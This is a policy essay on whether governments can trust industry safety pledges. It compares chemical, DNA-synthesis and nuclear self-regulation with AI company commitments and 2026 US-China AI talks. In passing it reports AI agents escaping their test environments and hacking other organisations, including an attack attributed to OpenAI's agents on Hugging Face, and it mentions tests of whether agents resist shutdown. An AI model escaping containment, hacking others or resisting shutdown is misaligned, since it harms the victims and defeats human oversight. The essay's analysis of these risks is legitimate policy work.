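Chemical companies run a voluntary safety programme, Responsible Care, which has members in the United States and China. Governments have praised the programme, but they negotiated a treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, to find out whether foreign plants were making ingredients for nerve gas. Both countries joined the convention, and since 1997 international inspectors have been able to visit private chemical plants in each.

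### Responsible Care

Responsible Care's principles predate the Bhopal disaster, although people often describe the programme as the chemical industry's response to it. According to *History of Responsible Care® Canada* by CIAC, the Canadian trade association that founded the programme, a group of industry leaders signed the principles in February 1984, at the end of a government study on how to regulate chemicals. That December, gas escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, reaching more than 500,000 people and killing an estimated 8,000 within two weeks. The association's board then voted unanimously to make the programme mandatory. Since 96% of members had already signed, the vote added few companies, but members could no longer drop the programme and stay in the association.

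The American association adopted Responsible Care a few years later, when the industry was unpopular. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Only people who lived near a plant distinguished one chemical company from another, so one company's accidents hurt the others, and careful companies had a reason to want the whole industry to improve.

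The American programme had ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing waste, for example, but let each company decide by how much, much as Seoul signatories choose their own thresholds. Each year companies graded their own progress and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive, which no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members called this arrangement a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

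Responsible Care still spread quickly. The Chemistry Industry Association of Canada says companies in 73 countries now practise it, including 96 of the world's 100 largest chemical producers. Standards vary, however. *Voluntary Codes*, a book on private governance, noted that in many countries a company could belong to the chemical industry association without joining the programme.

In September 2015, the heads of more than 300 Chinese chemical companies signed the programme's Global Charter in Shanghai. *All Aboard*, an article from the International Council of Chemical Associations, announced that "China has demonstrated its commitment" to managing chemicals safely, but it doesn't mention any promise by the Chinese government.

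Through Responsible Care, the industry mainly asked the public and regulators at home to trust it. Foreign governments offered the programme at most some praise. An industry spokesman quoted in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) pointed out that the world summit in Johannesburg had formally recognised the programme. A government can recognise a programme without giving up any of its own checks, so the recognition is poor evidence that governments relied on Responsible Care.

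### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox tested the programme with data that American plants had to report to the Environmental Protection Agency. Their study covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally release, and scored each plant by how far its releases were above or below that estimate.

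Companies that polluted more than others in their type of business were more likely to be members. A foreign official who took membership as a sign of a clean company would therefore have been wrong more often than right. Members also improved more slowly than non-members. The industry's total toxic releases fell by nearly half over the period, and the decline sped up after 1990 because non-members began improving faster.

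King and Lenox were cautious about the second result. When they compared each company only with itself over time, membership had no significant effect in either direction. Members might also have reported their releases more honestly at the start, which would have made them look dirtier than they were relative to non-members. The evidence that the programme did harm is therefore weaker than the evidence that it didn't help.

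Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, reached a harsher conclusion using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Companies choose whether to join the programme, so members may differ from non-members in ways that also affect pollution. To account for this, they used factors that predict membership but shouldn't directly affect a plant's pollution, such as whether its owner had belonged to the association before the programme existed. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equal to roughly four years of that decline.

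Membership may have worked better at preventing accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, found that it prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a 69.3% reduction. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate was less than a quarter as large, but it still implied savings of $180 million a year.

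An explosion destroys the company's plant and injures its staff, while routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours. The programme therefore seems to have done most where companies already had strong reasons of their own to be careful. If AI pledges work the same way, they should help more against models that damage their developer than against models that profit the developer but endanger people abroad.

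### What outside certification changed

By the late 1990s the industry had trouble showing that members were doing what they had promised. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, recount that in 1992 a campaign group telephoned 192 member plants to ask nine questions about their policies, which the programme required them to make public. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those, about 19 plants, answered every question. In 1998, after the association had introduced reviews by other companies, the group tried again, and only a quarter of plants were willing and able to share the required information.

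In 2002 the American association decided to require certification by outside auditors. Debra Phillips, who managed the programme, wrote in 2006 that government regulation had caught up with it. In 1988, 87% of the programme's requirements went beyond the law, but by 2002 only 25% did. Some members objected that certification would turn an ethical commitment into paperwork and that nobody had shown that it improved results.

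The second objection is fairly well supported. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible average effect on emissions (*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*). Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) studied 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on accidents either (*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*).

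One likely reason is that the auditors certified a company's management system, so a plant could have excellent records, trained staff and a clear chain of command and still release as much pollution as before. The audits under the 2026 accord have the same weakness.

King still argues, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes depend on impartial evaluation and on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation. That fits the evidence, since Responsible Care's certification added an evaluator without much of a threat.

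Outsiders could discover this only because American law required plants to report their pollution. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. A foreign government would have learned more from those reports than from the industry's pledge.

### Inspectors in private plants

Before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, a state might give little weight even to another government's word. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. China denied it, but the United States accepted the denial only after inspectors searched the ship in Saudi Arabia and found no such chemicals.

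The convention gave both sides a regular procedure. It sorts chemicals into three schedules, from those with almost no commercial use to those that industry makes in bulk, and works roughly like this:

1. Companies report what they make, use and trade to an authority in their own country.
2. The government turns these reports into a yearly declaration to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague. UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* says that Britain's declarations draw on information from companies, universities and public bodies, and that those on past activity are due within 90 days of the end of the year.
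3. OPCW inspectors visit some of the declared plants to verify that nobody there is making or using the chemicals for weapons.
4. A government that suspects a violation can demand a "challenge" inspection of another country's site.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states rely on what private companies report, but each government is responsible for its own declaration. If an American company hid a production line, the United States would have submitted a false declaration to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

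Companies helped design this system. The chemical industry took an active part in the negotiations from 1986, according to *Genesis and Historical Development*, published by India's national authority for the convention (NACWC). The Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms* reported that at a 1989 conference in Canberra, representatives of 95% of the world's chemical producers promised 70 governments that they would help achieve a ban. Until then, the big producers had disagreed about whether to accept inspections, and trade secrets had been a major obstacle in the treaty talks.

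American companies then worked on both problems. According to *Industry, business support CWC*, a Federation of American Scientists fact sheet supporting the treaty, they helped write the rules on inspections and confidential information and held seven full trial inspections at chemical plants. The trials let companies find out what inspectors could learn before they had to admit them.

Chemical companies had commercial reasons to cooperate with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Few of them sold anything the treaty would ban outright, and it prohibited trade in Schedule 2 chemicals with countries that didn't join. A company whose government refused to join could therefore lose foreign customers. None of the AI pledges puts companies that don't sign at a disadvantage.

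Industry support also had limits. ICCA's *The role of industry in the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a paper for the treaty's 2008 review conference, argued that routine inspections exist to build confidence and that governments should use challenge inspections to catch cheats. But no government requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, so they relied mostly on routine inspections. Diplomat Magazine reported 241 of these a year when the treaty had 191 members, two fewer than it has now.

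The United States limited its own exposure too. It accepted foreign inspectors in private plants, but its implementing law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country for analysis.

The treaty has had serious failures. In March 2026 the OPCW (2026) reported that only 131 of the 193 members had told it they had passed all the basic laws the treaty requires. It had also spent more than 11 years seeking a truthful account from Syria, whose first declaration was inaccurate and incomplete and whose armed forces had used chemical weapons. Even after a new Syrian government promised to cooperate, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared before inspectors could examine them in January 2026. Officials said a scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them.

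A treaty with inspectors can't guarantee that a state will be honest. But Syria had made a declaration, so the OPCW could say publicly that it was false. No government has made a similar declaration vouching for the AI companies' reports.

### Screening orders for DNA

Gene synthesis companies make DNA to order and ship it to laboratories. Most orders are for ordinary research, but a customer could try to buy genetic material from a dangerous pathogen. A careful provider therefore compares the requested sequence with databases of pathogens and toxins, and specialists review any worrying match. It also checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason to want the material. If it isn't satisfied, it refuses the order and may report it.

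Five gene synthesis companies agreed on a common protocol in November 2009 and founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). Bionity's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* (2009) reported that the companies said they had about 80% of the world's capacity. The protocol covers screening orders and customers, keeping records, refusing and reporting orders, and complying with regulations. Members have also agreed not to make any DNA whose closest match is the smallpox virus.

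The consortium of DNA synthesis companies had 23 members by 2022, according to *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), from EBRC, an American engineering-biology group. A company has to demonstrate that it can screen orders before it joins, but nobody tests it again. The entry test makes membership better than the AI pledges, which companies could sign without passing any test, but it gives a foreign government little idea of how a member screens orders years later.

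The membership includes both American and Chinese companies. GenScript, one of the five founders, started in New Jersey and has its main operations in Nanjing. The Chinese genomics company BGI has also joined. Members from both countries therefore follow the same protocol, whereas the two countries' main AI developers have no shared protocol.

But membership hasn't made the US government trust BGI. The Commerce Department put some of BGI's units on a trade blacklist in 2020 and others in 2023, citing surveillance and, in 2023, the risk that genetic data would reach China's military. Neither concern was about how well BGI screens orders. A company can fully follow a shared safety rule and still be seen as serving a rival state.

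The US government has used industry screening mainly to control its own spending. Under a 2024 White House framework, federally funded researchers were to buy synthetic DNA only from providers that said they met its screening standards. The provider Eurofins Genomics Blue Heron attests on its website that it complies and promises to update the statement if that changes. A provider that couldn't make this statement would lose federally funded customers.

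In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new version. Blue Heron's statement refers to the Biden administration's order on AI, which Trump had already revoked. Even a company that wanted to follow the government's standard could reasonably have been unsure which standard applied.

China's Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, requires buyers to register purchases of biological agents and equipment that are on a control list, and bans individuals from buying them. It doesn't set out a screening procedure for DNA providers. Tianjin University developed the voluntary Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, released the same year, with Johns Hopkins University and an international network of science academies. The guidelines contain ten principles for scientists and research institutions, covering topics including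 ethics, training and the handling of risky findings. American and Chinese experts agreed on the text, but an American official couldn't use it to tell whether a Chinese provider had checked an order.

In 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that 36 of 38 nucleic acid providers had filled orders they should have stopped, which suggests caution about providers everywhere. EBRC's *Building International Best Practices For Robust Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* warns that new AI design tools can help people conceal harmful sequences, making screening harder. Malicious customers also choose where to order, so even perfect screening by members with 80% of the world's capacity would not stop 80% of the danger.

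The 2024 framework is only limited evidence that a government will accept another country's industry screening as sufficient. The criterion was whether a provider complied, so an American laboratory could in principle have bought from a foreign provider that stated it did. But the US government would then have been accepting a foreign company's promise to follow American rules when selling to American-funded customers. It would take much more trust to accept China's own arrangements as sufficient when a Shenzhen provider fills an order from a Shenzhen customer, and a rival would need that kind of trust to rely on the AIIA commitments.

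### Reactor operators

Nuclear power has the best record of peer review between rival countries. Operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow in 1989, three years after the Chernobyl accident. Its members run nearly all the world's commercial reactors, including those in the United States, Russia and China. Teams of engineers from other operators visit a plant, watch how its staff work, and report any weaknesses to its managers.

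Operators accept these visits because they share the consequences of one another's accidents. After the Fukushima disaster in Japan in 2011, Germany shut eight of its reactors within months, although nothing had gone wrong at any of them. Operators in the United States also share financial liability, since the law makes all of them contribute if one has an accident too costly for its insurance. An American operator therefore has good reason to want a Chinese or Russian plant to be safe, and it hardly ever competes with that plant for customers.

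But national regulators still license and inspect nuclear plants rather than leaving safety to WANO. Its peer reviews help operators that want to improve, but they are confidential, so a rival government sees few of the results. They also don't always prevent accidents, since the owner of the Fukushima plant was a member.

WANO's American forerunner, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, could also call on a regulator. King and Lenox note that it twice passed its findings to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. The political scientist Joseph Rees called the commission the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". AI companies could copy the peer reviews fairly easily, but neither the United States nor China yet has a regulator with clear power to shut down a model because it is dangerous.

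### How AI differs

| | Chemical weapons treaty | DNA screening | Nuclear peer review | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies involved | Thousands | A few dozen large providers, and many small ones | Nearly all reactor operators | Perhaps 15 leading developers |
| Can outsiders see a breach? | Often, at declared plants | Only by testing providers | Other operators can | Seldom |
| What a company gains by cheating | Little, for most | Lower costs and a few more orders | Lower costs | Possibly a lead over competitors |
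| Military value of what it gives up | Low by the 1990s | Low for most states | Almost none | High |

The one clear advantage for AI is the small number of leading companies. The Chemical Weapons Convention affected about 2,000 companies in the United States alone, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*. Inspectors or peer reviewers could visit every leading AI developer in the United States and China several times a year. But the number may grow, because cheaper training and open weights let more companies build on dangerous capabilities.

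Breaches of AI safety pledges are harder to detect than breaches in chemistry or nuclear power. A chemical plant stays in one place and leaves traces that a laboratory can analyse, and a power reactor is very hard to hide, but a copy of a model's weights fits on a few disks. DNA screening is a closer comparison, because outsiders mostly find failures by testing providers. In AI, they can do this only with models they can access.

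AI companies would also gain more by cheating than chemical companies did. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, observes that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, which tempts each company to let the others make the effort. Chemical companies did this just to save money on pollution control, but an AI company that skips a long safety test might reach the market months before its competitors, including those in the other country.

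It is less clear whether AI companies share the blame for one another's accidents as nuclear operators do. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face brought more scrutiny to the whole American industry, so Anthropic had some reason to care about OpenAI's safety. American and Chinese companies probably have less reason to care about each other's. If an American model caused a disaster, Beijing might restrict its own developers, but it might also advertise Chinese models as safer. Reactor operators are less tempted to do this because a frightened public seldom distinguishes foreign reactors from domestic ones.

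The biggest difference between chemical weapons and AI is their military value. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1990 to stop making chemical weapons and destroy most of their stocks, two years before negotiators finished the Chemical Weapons Convention. They let inspectors into private plants after deciding they could do without the weapons. Neither the United States nor China has decided it can do without AI that finds software flaws or plans military operations, and each would suspect the other's inspectors of coming to copy it.

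Help with biological weapons is an exception, because both governments have renounced those weapons by treaty. AI companies also have little to gain by selling that kind of help, just as most chemical companies had little to gain from nerve gas. Both sides would therefore give up much less by allowing an inspection of whether a model helps people make pathogens than by allowing an inspection of everything the model can do. The narrower inspection would still have to protect trade secrets, and the chemical companies spent years working out how to do that.

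## How have Washington and Beijing treated each other's company pledges?

Neither the United States nor China appears to have decided to take the other's AI companies at their word, even though AI has no international inspectors. Both countries let international inspectors into their chemical plants, so they don't have to rely on what the other's chemical companies say.

A government relies on a foreign company's pledge when it drops a precaution or limits its own actions because it expects the company to keep its promise. Washington would be relying on the AIIA commitments, for example, if it let a Chinese company buy better chips because the company had promised to red-team its models. A government can know about a pledge, or report it on state television, without relying on it.

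Neither government cites the other country's company pledges as a reason for restraint in the official statements described below. These statements come mostly from the presidents' three meetings in 2026 and the press coverage around them, so they are far from a complete record. A systematic search of Chinese ministry briefings, congressional hearings and state media might turn up an exception. But a government relying on foreign pledges would probably also show it in its policies, and the policies of late 2026 suggest that neither government was doing so.

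### The dialogue and the incident channel

The two governments held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, then held no more for two years. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side. MIIT, the ministry behind the AIIA commitments, had only a supporting role on the Chinese side.

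President Trump and President Xi agreed to start a new dialogue on AI when Trump visited China in May 2026. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the planned talks on "AI protocols" one of the visit's three most important achievements. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson quoted in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) said the two countries needed to work together on developing and governing AI.

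*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the first talks took place in September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. Expectations were low. The analyst Paul Triolo predicted that officials would try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*). Even that agreement would have been useful, since the White House and Seoul commitments define the frontier differently.

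At the summit, the presidents agreed on the channel for AI incidents and on another round of the dialogue by November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. Before the summit, the United States had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). Stan also quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who supported dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

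The channel is a precaution in case safeguards fail, including those that companies have promised. The two governments' most concrete agreement on AI therefore doesn't depend on believing any company. This doesn't prove that the governments think the promises are worthless, because people can want a precaution even when they expect safeguards to work.

### "Tremendous self-policing"

On 26 September, the day Xi flew home, Trump rejected closer cooperation on AI. "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot," he told reporters, as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He added that people who wanted to slow AI development were trying to "stop our progress".

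Three days later Trump and six executives signed the 2026 accord. CityNews' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) quotes him as seeing "tremendous self-policing" among the companies. He also said the Justice Department and the FBI already provided regulation. Earlier the same day he had promised never to "stifle" the technology.

Trump still rejected joint regulation after the accord. The Ukrainian outlet Babel's *Трамп заявив, що не хоче співпрацювати з Китаєм у регулюванні ШІ* relayed a Reuters report that he didn't want to work with Xi on it, because this would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese competitors. Trump had claimed on social media that Xi agreed with his plan to leave things as they were, but Xi had apparently argued for more active regulation.

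These remarks make it hard for Beijing to read the accord as American restraint. Trump said repeatedly that the United States would not slow down. If he had wanted to reassure China, he could have said that the accord might delay American companies somewhat and that he accepted the delay. The accord might still prevent some accidents, but Trump, its most powerful sponsor, has told Beijing not to expect the United States to give up any of its lead.

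In an AFP preview of the November talks carried by The Straits Times, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said Trump had more leeway to approve discussions with China because he believed the United States was ahead in AI. Trump had used the same lead as a reason not to cooperate. If Chan is right, Beijing has to worry that American interest in talks would fade as Chinese models caught up.

American journalists were often sceptical of the accord. Sanger asked why anyone would think voluntary protections were enough after a summer in which AI agents had escaped their test environments and hacked other companies. He pointed out that drug companies can't approve their own drugs, and that OpenAI and Anthropic need more government approvals for a new data centre than for the models it will help create. But he considered the accord's use of outside experts an improvement on the 2023 pledge.

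China's state broadcaster, CCTV, covered the accord the next day. *多家美科技企业签署人工智能安全自律协议* (2026) names the six executives, describes the four layers of control and mentions the companies' plan to meet regularly about standards. The headline calls the accord a 自律 (self-discipline) agreement, the term Chinese organisations use for their own industry pledges. Citing American media, CCTV also reported that the promises were voluntary and that the text listed no government enforcement or penalties for breaking them.

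The news report is fairly neutral. It contains no mockery of the accord and no reaction from a Chinese official, and it doesn't suggest that the accord made China safer or that Chinese companies should respond with a similar promise. One news item can't establish what the Chinese leadership thinks, but anyone in Beijing who watched it would have learned about the accord and its main weakness at the same time.

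### An incident channel needs incidents

In October, Lee and Hedlin argued that the new channel would carry little information, because neither American nor Chinese companies supply what it needs. They noted that the accord doesn't require American companies to tell a regulator about safety problems and sets no deadline for reporting them. The administration's new Super Intelligence Force is working on ways to report AI incidents, but it isn't a regulator, so somebody else would have to turn its recommendations into enforceable rules.

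The Chinese government has more power to demand information. According to Lee and Hedlin, the CAC has recently required safety tests, ways to trace models and protection against loss of control. But China has no specialised central body for AI safety, and the research institutes that employ many of its experts can't demand access to a company's best models or internal records.

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that some people had likened the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The comparison is too generous, because an American president could ask his own armed forces whether a missile had launched by accident. If an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese bank, however, the records that explain what happened will probably belong to a company.

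Some invented numbers show how much gets lost on the way. Suppose companies notice 80% of their serious incidents, tell their government about half of those, and the government passes on 70% of what it hears. The other country would then learn of

0.80 × 0.50 × 0.70 = 28%

of serious incidents. If a law made companies report 95% of the incidents they noticed, the share would rise to about 53%, even if the government were no more open than before.

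A government can sometimes learn about an incident from the victim instead. The Chinese bank might notice the intrusion before the American developer did, and Beijing could then use the channel to ask Washington about it. Lee and Hedlin's argument is therefore weaker when an attack does visible damage. But Washington would still need the company's records to give a useful answer, and an incident that happens entirely inside a laboratory has no outside victim to report it. Sanger notes that virtually all the recent cases came to light after the fact, so even honest companies may report late.

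Lee and Hedlin want Washington to make testing mandatory for frontier models. They also want an industry body or government agency, rather than the companies, to choose and pay the auditors. For China, they suggest that the CAC set the reporting rules while technical bodies develop and check the tests. They expect binding, verifiable agreements between the two countries to take a long time and think both should make these domestic changes without waiting for them.

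### Suspicion on both sides

Chinese developers have shown little interest in American calls to slow down. After Dario Amodei urged frontier companies to pace their work, Chinese companies led by DeepSeek and Xiaomi released 16 models in one month, according to NDTV Profit. A DeepSeek engineer told Nikkei Asia that he rejected the idea because he didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable.

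The engineer's objection is partly commercial. DeepSeek attracts developers by letting them download its models, while Anthropic and OpenAI mainly sell access to closed ones. A slowdown that began while the American companies were ahead could also preserve their lead. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work in 2026, which suggests the warnings were not only a tactic. But the pauses don't resolve the engineer's objection, because a company can sincerely fear its models and still charge a great deal for them.

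US companies and officials, in turn, have accused Chinese developers of distilling US models, which means training other models on their outputs. NDTV Profit reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulently created accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. OpenAI and US officials have made similar accusations against DeepSeek and Moonshot.

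If DeepSeek and MiniMax copied Claude's answers, as Anthropic alleges, Washington has some reason to doubt their safety pledges. DeepSeek has signed the AIIA commitments, and MiniMax has signed both those and the Seoul commitments. But Anthropic competes with both companies, and copying Claude's answers is weak evidence about whether a company tests if its models can help with pathogens.

Bessent has complained more directly about Chinese models. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, he called for American labs to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. His worry has some basis. Forbes reported that a Chinese-speaking hacker had used AI agents, including models from DeepSeek and Moonshot, to attack as many as 100 organisations. But the hacker also used an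 older version of Claude, so the case doesn't clearly show that Chinese models are worse.

Bessent objected to what people do with Chinese models, not to the AIIA commitments or any other pledge. The criticism that Chinese signatories haven't kept their promises has come mainly from researchers such as Elmgren and her colleagues. An official who thinks the best protection is a better American model may see little point in checking whether Alibaba kept its pledge.

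### New chip controls before the next summit

In a speech in early November, Bessent looked ahead to more talks. According to The Straits Times, he expected the two countries "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He also wanted them to share ideas on keeping "human judgment firmly in command".

The company pledges are mainly about testing before release, so officials who exchanged best practices would discuss many of the same topics. But American officials could learn a useful test from China without believing that every Chinese company runs it. In the quoted passages, Bessent didn't mention what companies in either country had promised.

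On 16 November, three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced AI chips. Chinese companies had been able to rent computing power from data centres in other countries. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the new rule requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. The rule took effect on the day of the meeting.

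Chip controls are a policy of denial, meant to prevent a rival from building a capability. Under a policy of assurance, a government accepts that the rival may have the capability and looks for evidence that it will act responsibly. The new rule, as reported, does not take safety pledges into account. A Chinese company would get no easier access to chips by signing both the Seoul and AIIA commitments, and an American company would be exempt even if it had signed no pledges.

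Trump also told Fox News that the United States might sell Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. He therefore tied relaxing the controls to the chip's age rather than the buyer's conduct.

The rule is imperfect evidence of how Washington regards the pledges, because Washington has other reasons to restrict chips. It worries about the Chinese military, which none of the pledges covers, so it could believe every promise about accidental harm and still want to withhold the chips. An economist quoted in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* attributed the latest curbs to divisions within the administration. But if Washington had started to rely on assurances instead of denying China chips, it would probably have loosened the controls somewhere, and in November it tightened them.

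China's foreign ministry called the rule a typical case of economic coercion, according to the CNN report in Head Topics' *トランプ氏と習氏、AI分野での協力誇示 それでも突きつけられる厳しい現実*. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted.

### Four accounts of the Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit, but the public accounts of what they agreed don't match very well. The table draws on NDTV for the Chinese readout, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) for Trump's interview with NBC, KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) for his press conference, and AsiaOne for Bessent's interview.

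| Account | Date | What the presidents agreed | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese readout | 19 November | Greater cooperation on AI | What the cooperation involves |
| Trump on NBC | 19 November | At least minimal limits on AI would be good | What "minimal" means, which he said they hadn't discussed |
| Trump at the White House | 20 November | "Joint guardrails" | Their content, their timing and how they would apply |
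| Bessent on CNBC | 20 November | Humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI | How either side would check |

The White House had not released its own readout when the first reports appeared, so the American version comes from two men's remarks to the press. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) sets Bessent's account beside that of Xinhua, China's state news agency, which reported Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". This aim is broader but vaguer than Bessent's, and the quoted passage doesn't mention military decisions. Unless Beijing publishes the commitment Bessent described, Washington may find it hard to hold Xi to it.

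Trump's phrase "joint guardrails" was quite a change from his position in September. Joint guardrails would be a promise between governments, which no company pledge has been. But BigGo Finance reported that on the day of the meeting he also gave a speech rejecting strong regulation of AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) described the two leaders' approaches as contrasting. A Chinese official would be wise to wait for a written text before relying on the phrase.

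It is also unclear whether the November round of the official dialogue took place. The Straits Times had treated the presidents' meeting itself as the occasion for AI safety talks. AsiaOne and KJZZ report what Trump and Bessent said about that meeting but don't mention a separate session of officials or technical experts. The governments may have held one quietly, or counted the presidents' conversation as the exchange they had promised.

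An executive's departure doesn't release the company from a pledge, but it can quickly deprive a foreign government of the particular person whose signature it was asked to trust.

### Experts as a substitute for trust

Some researchers think contact between experts can build confidence that governments later use. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security for seven years. David Edelman, a participant, said in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) that it happens in a context "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) reports that Chinese officials and think tanks met American participants at a separate dialogue in Beijing in August 2026, where AI was among the topics.

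Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues for frequent meetings between technical experts in the two governments. It warns against treating these meetings as negotiations in which the two sides trade concessions. The governments would then not have to agree on chip sales before an expert could explain how to test whether an agent resists shutdown.

There is a little evidence for this view. The Geneva talks may have helped produce Presidents Xi and Biden's statement on nuclear weapons six months later, though the two governments were also negotiating it elsewhere. The official AI dialogue then lapsed, so even a successful exchange can stop when politics changes.

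Companies could contribute a good deal, since their staff know the most about frontier models. If engineers from OpenAI and Zhipu agreed on a test for whether a model gives dangerous help with pathogens, their governments could adopt it without trusting either company's pledge, much as diplomats used what chemical companies had learned from trial inspections. But after the distillation accusations and the Nvidia scandal, an American executive might hesitate to meet Chinese counterparts without official encouragement. The governments could offer that encouragement by inviting company engineers to the next round of their dialogue.
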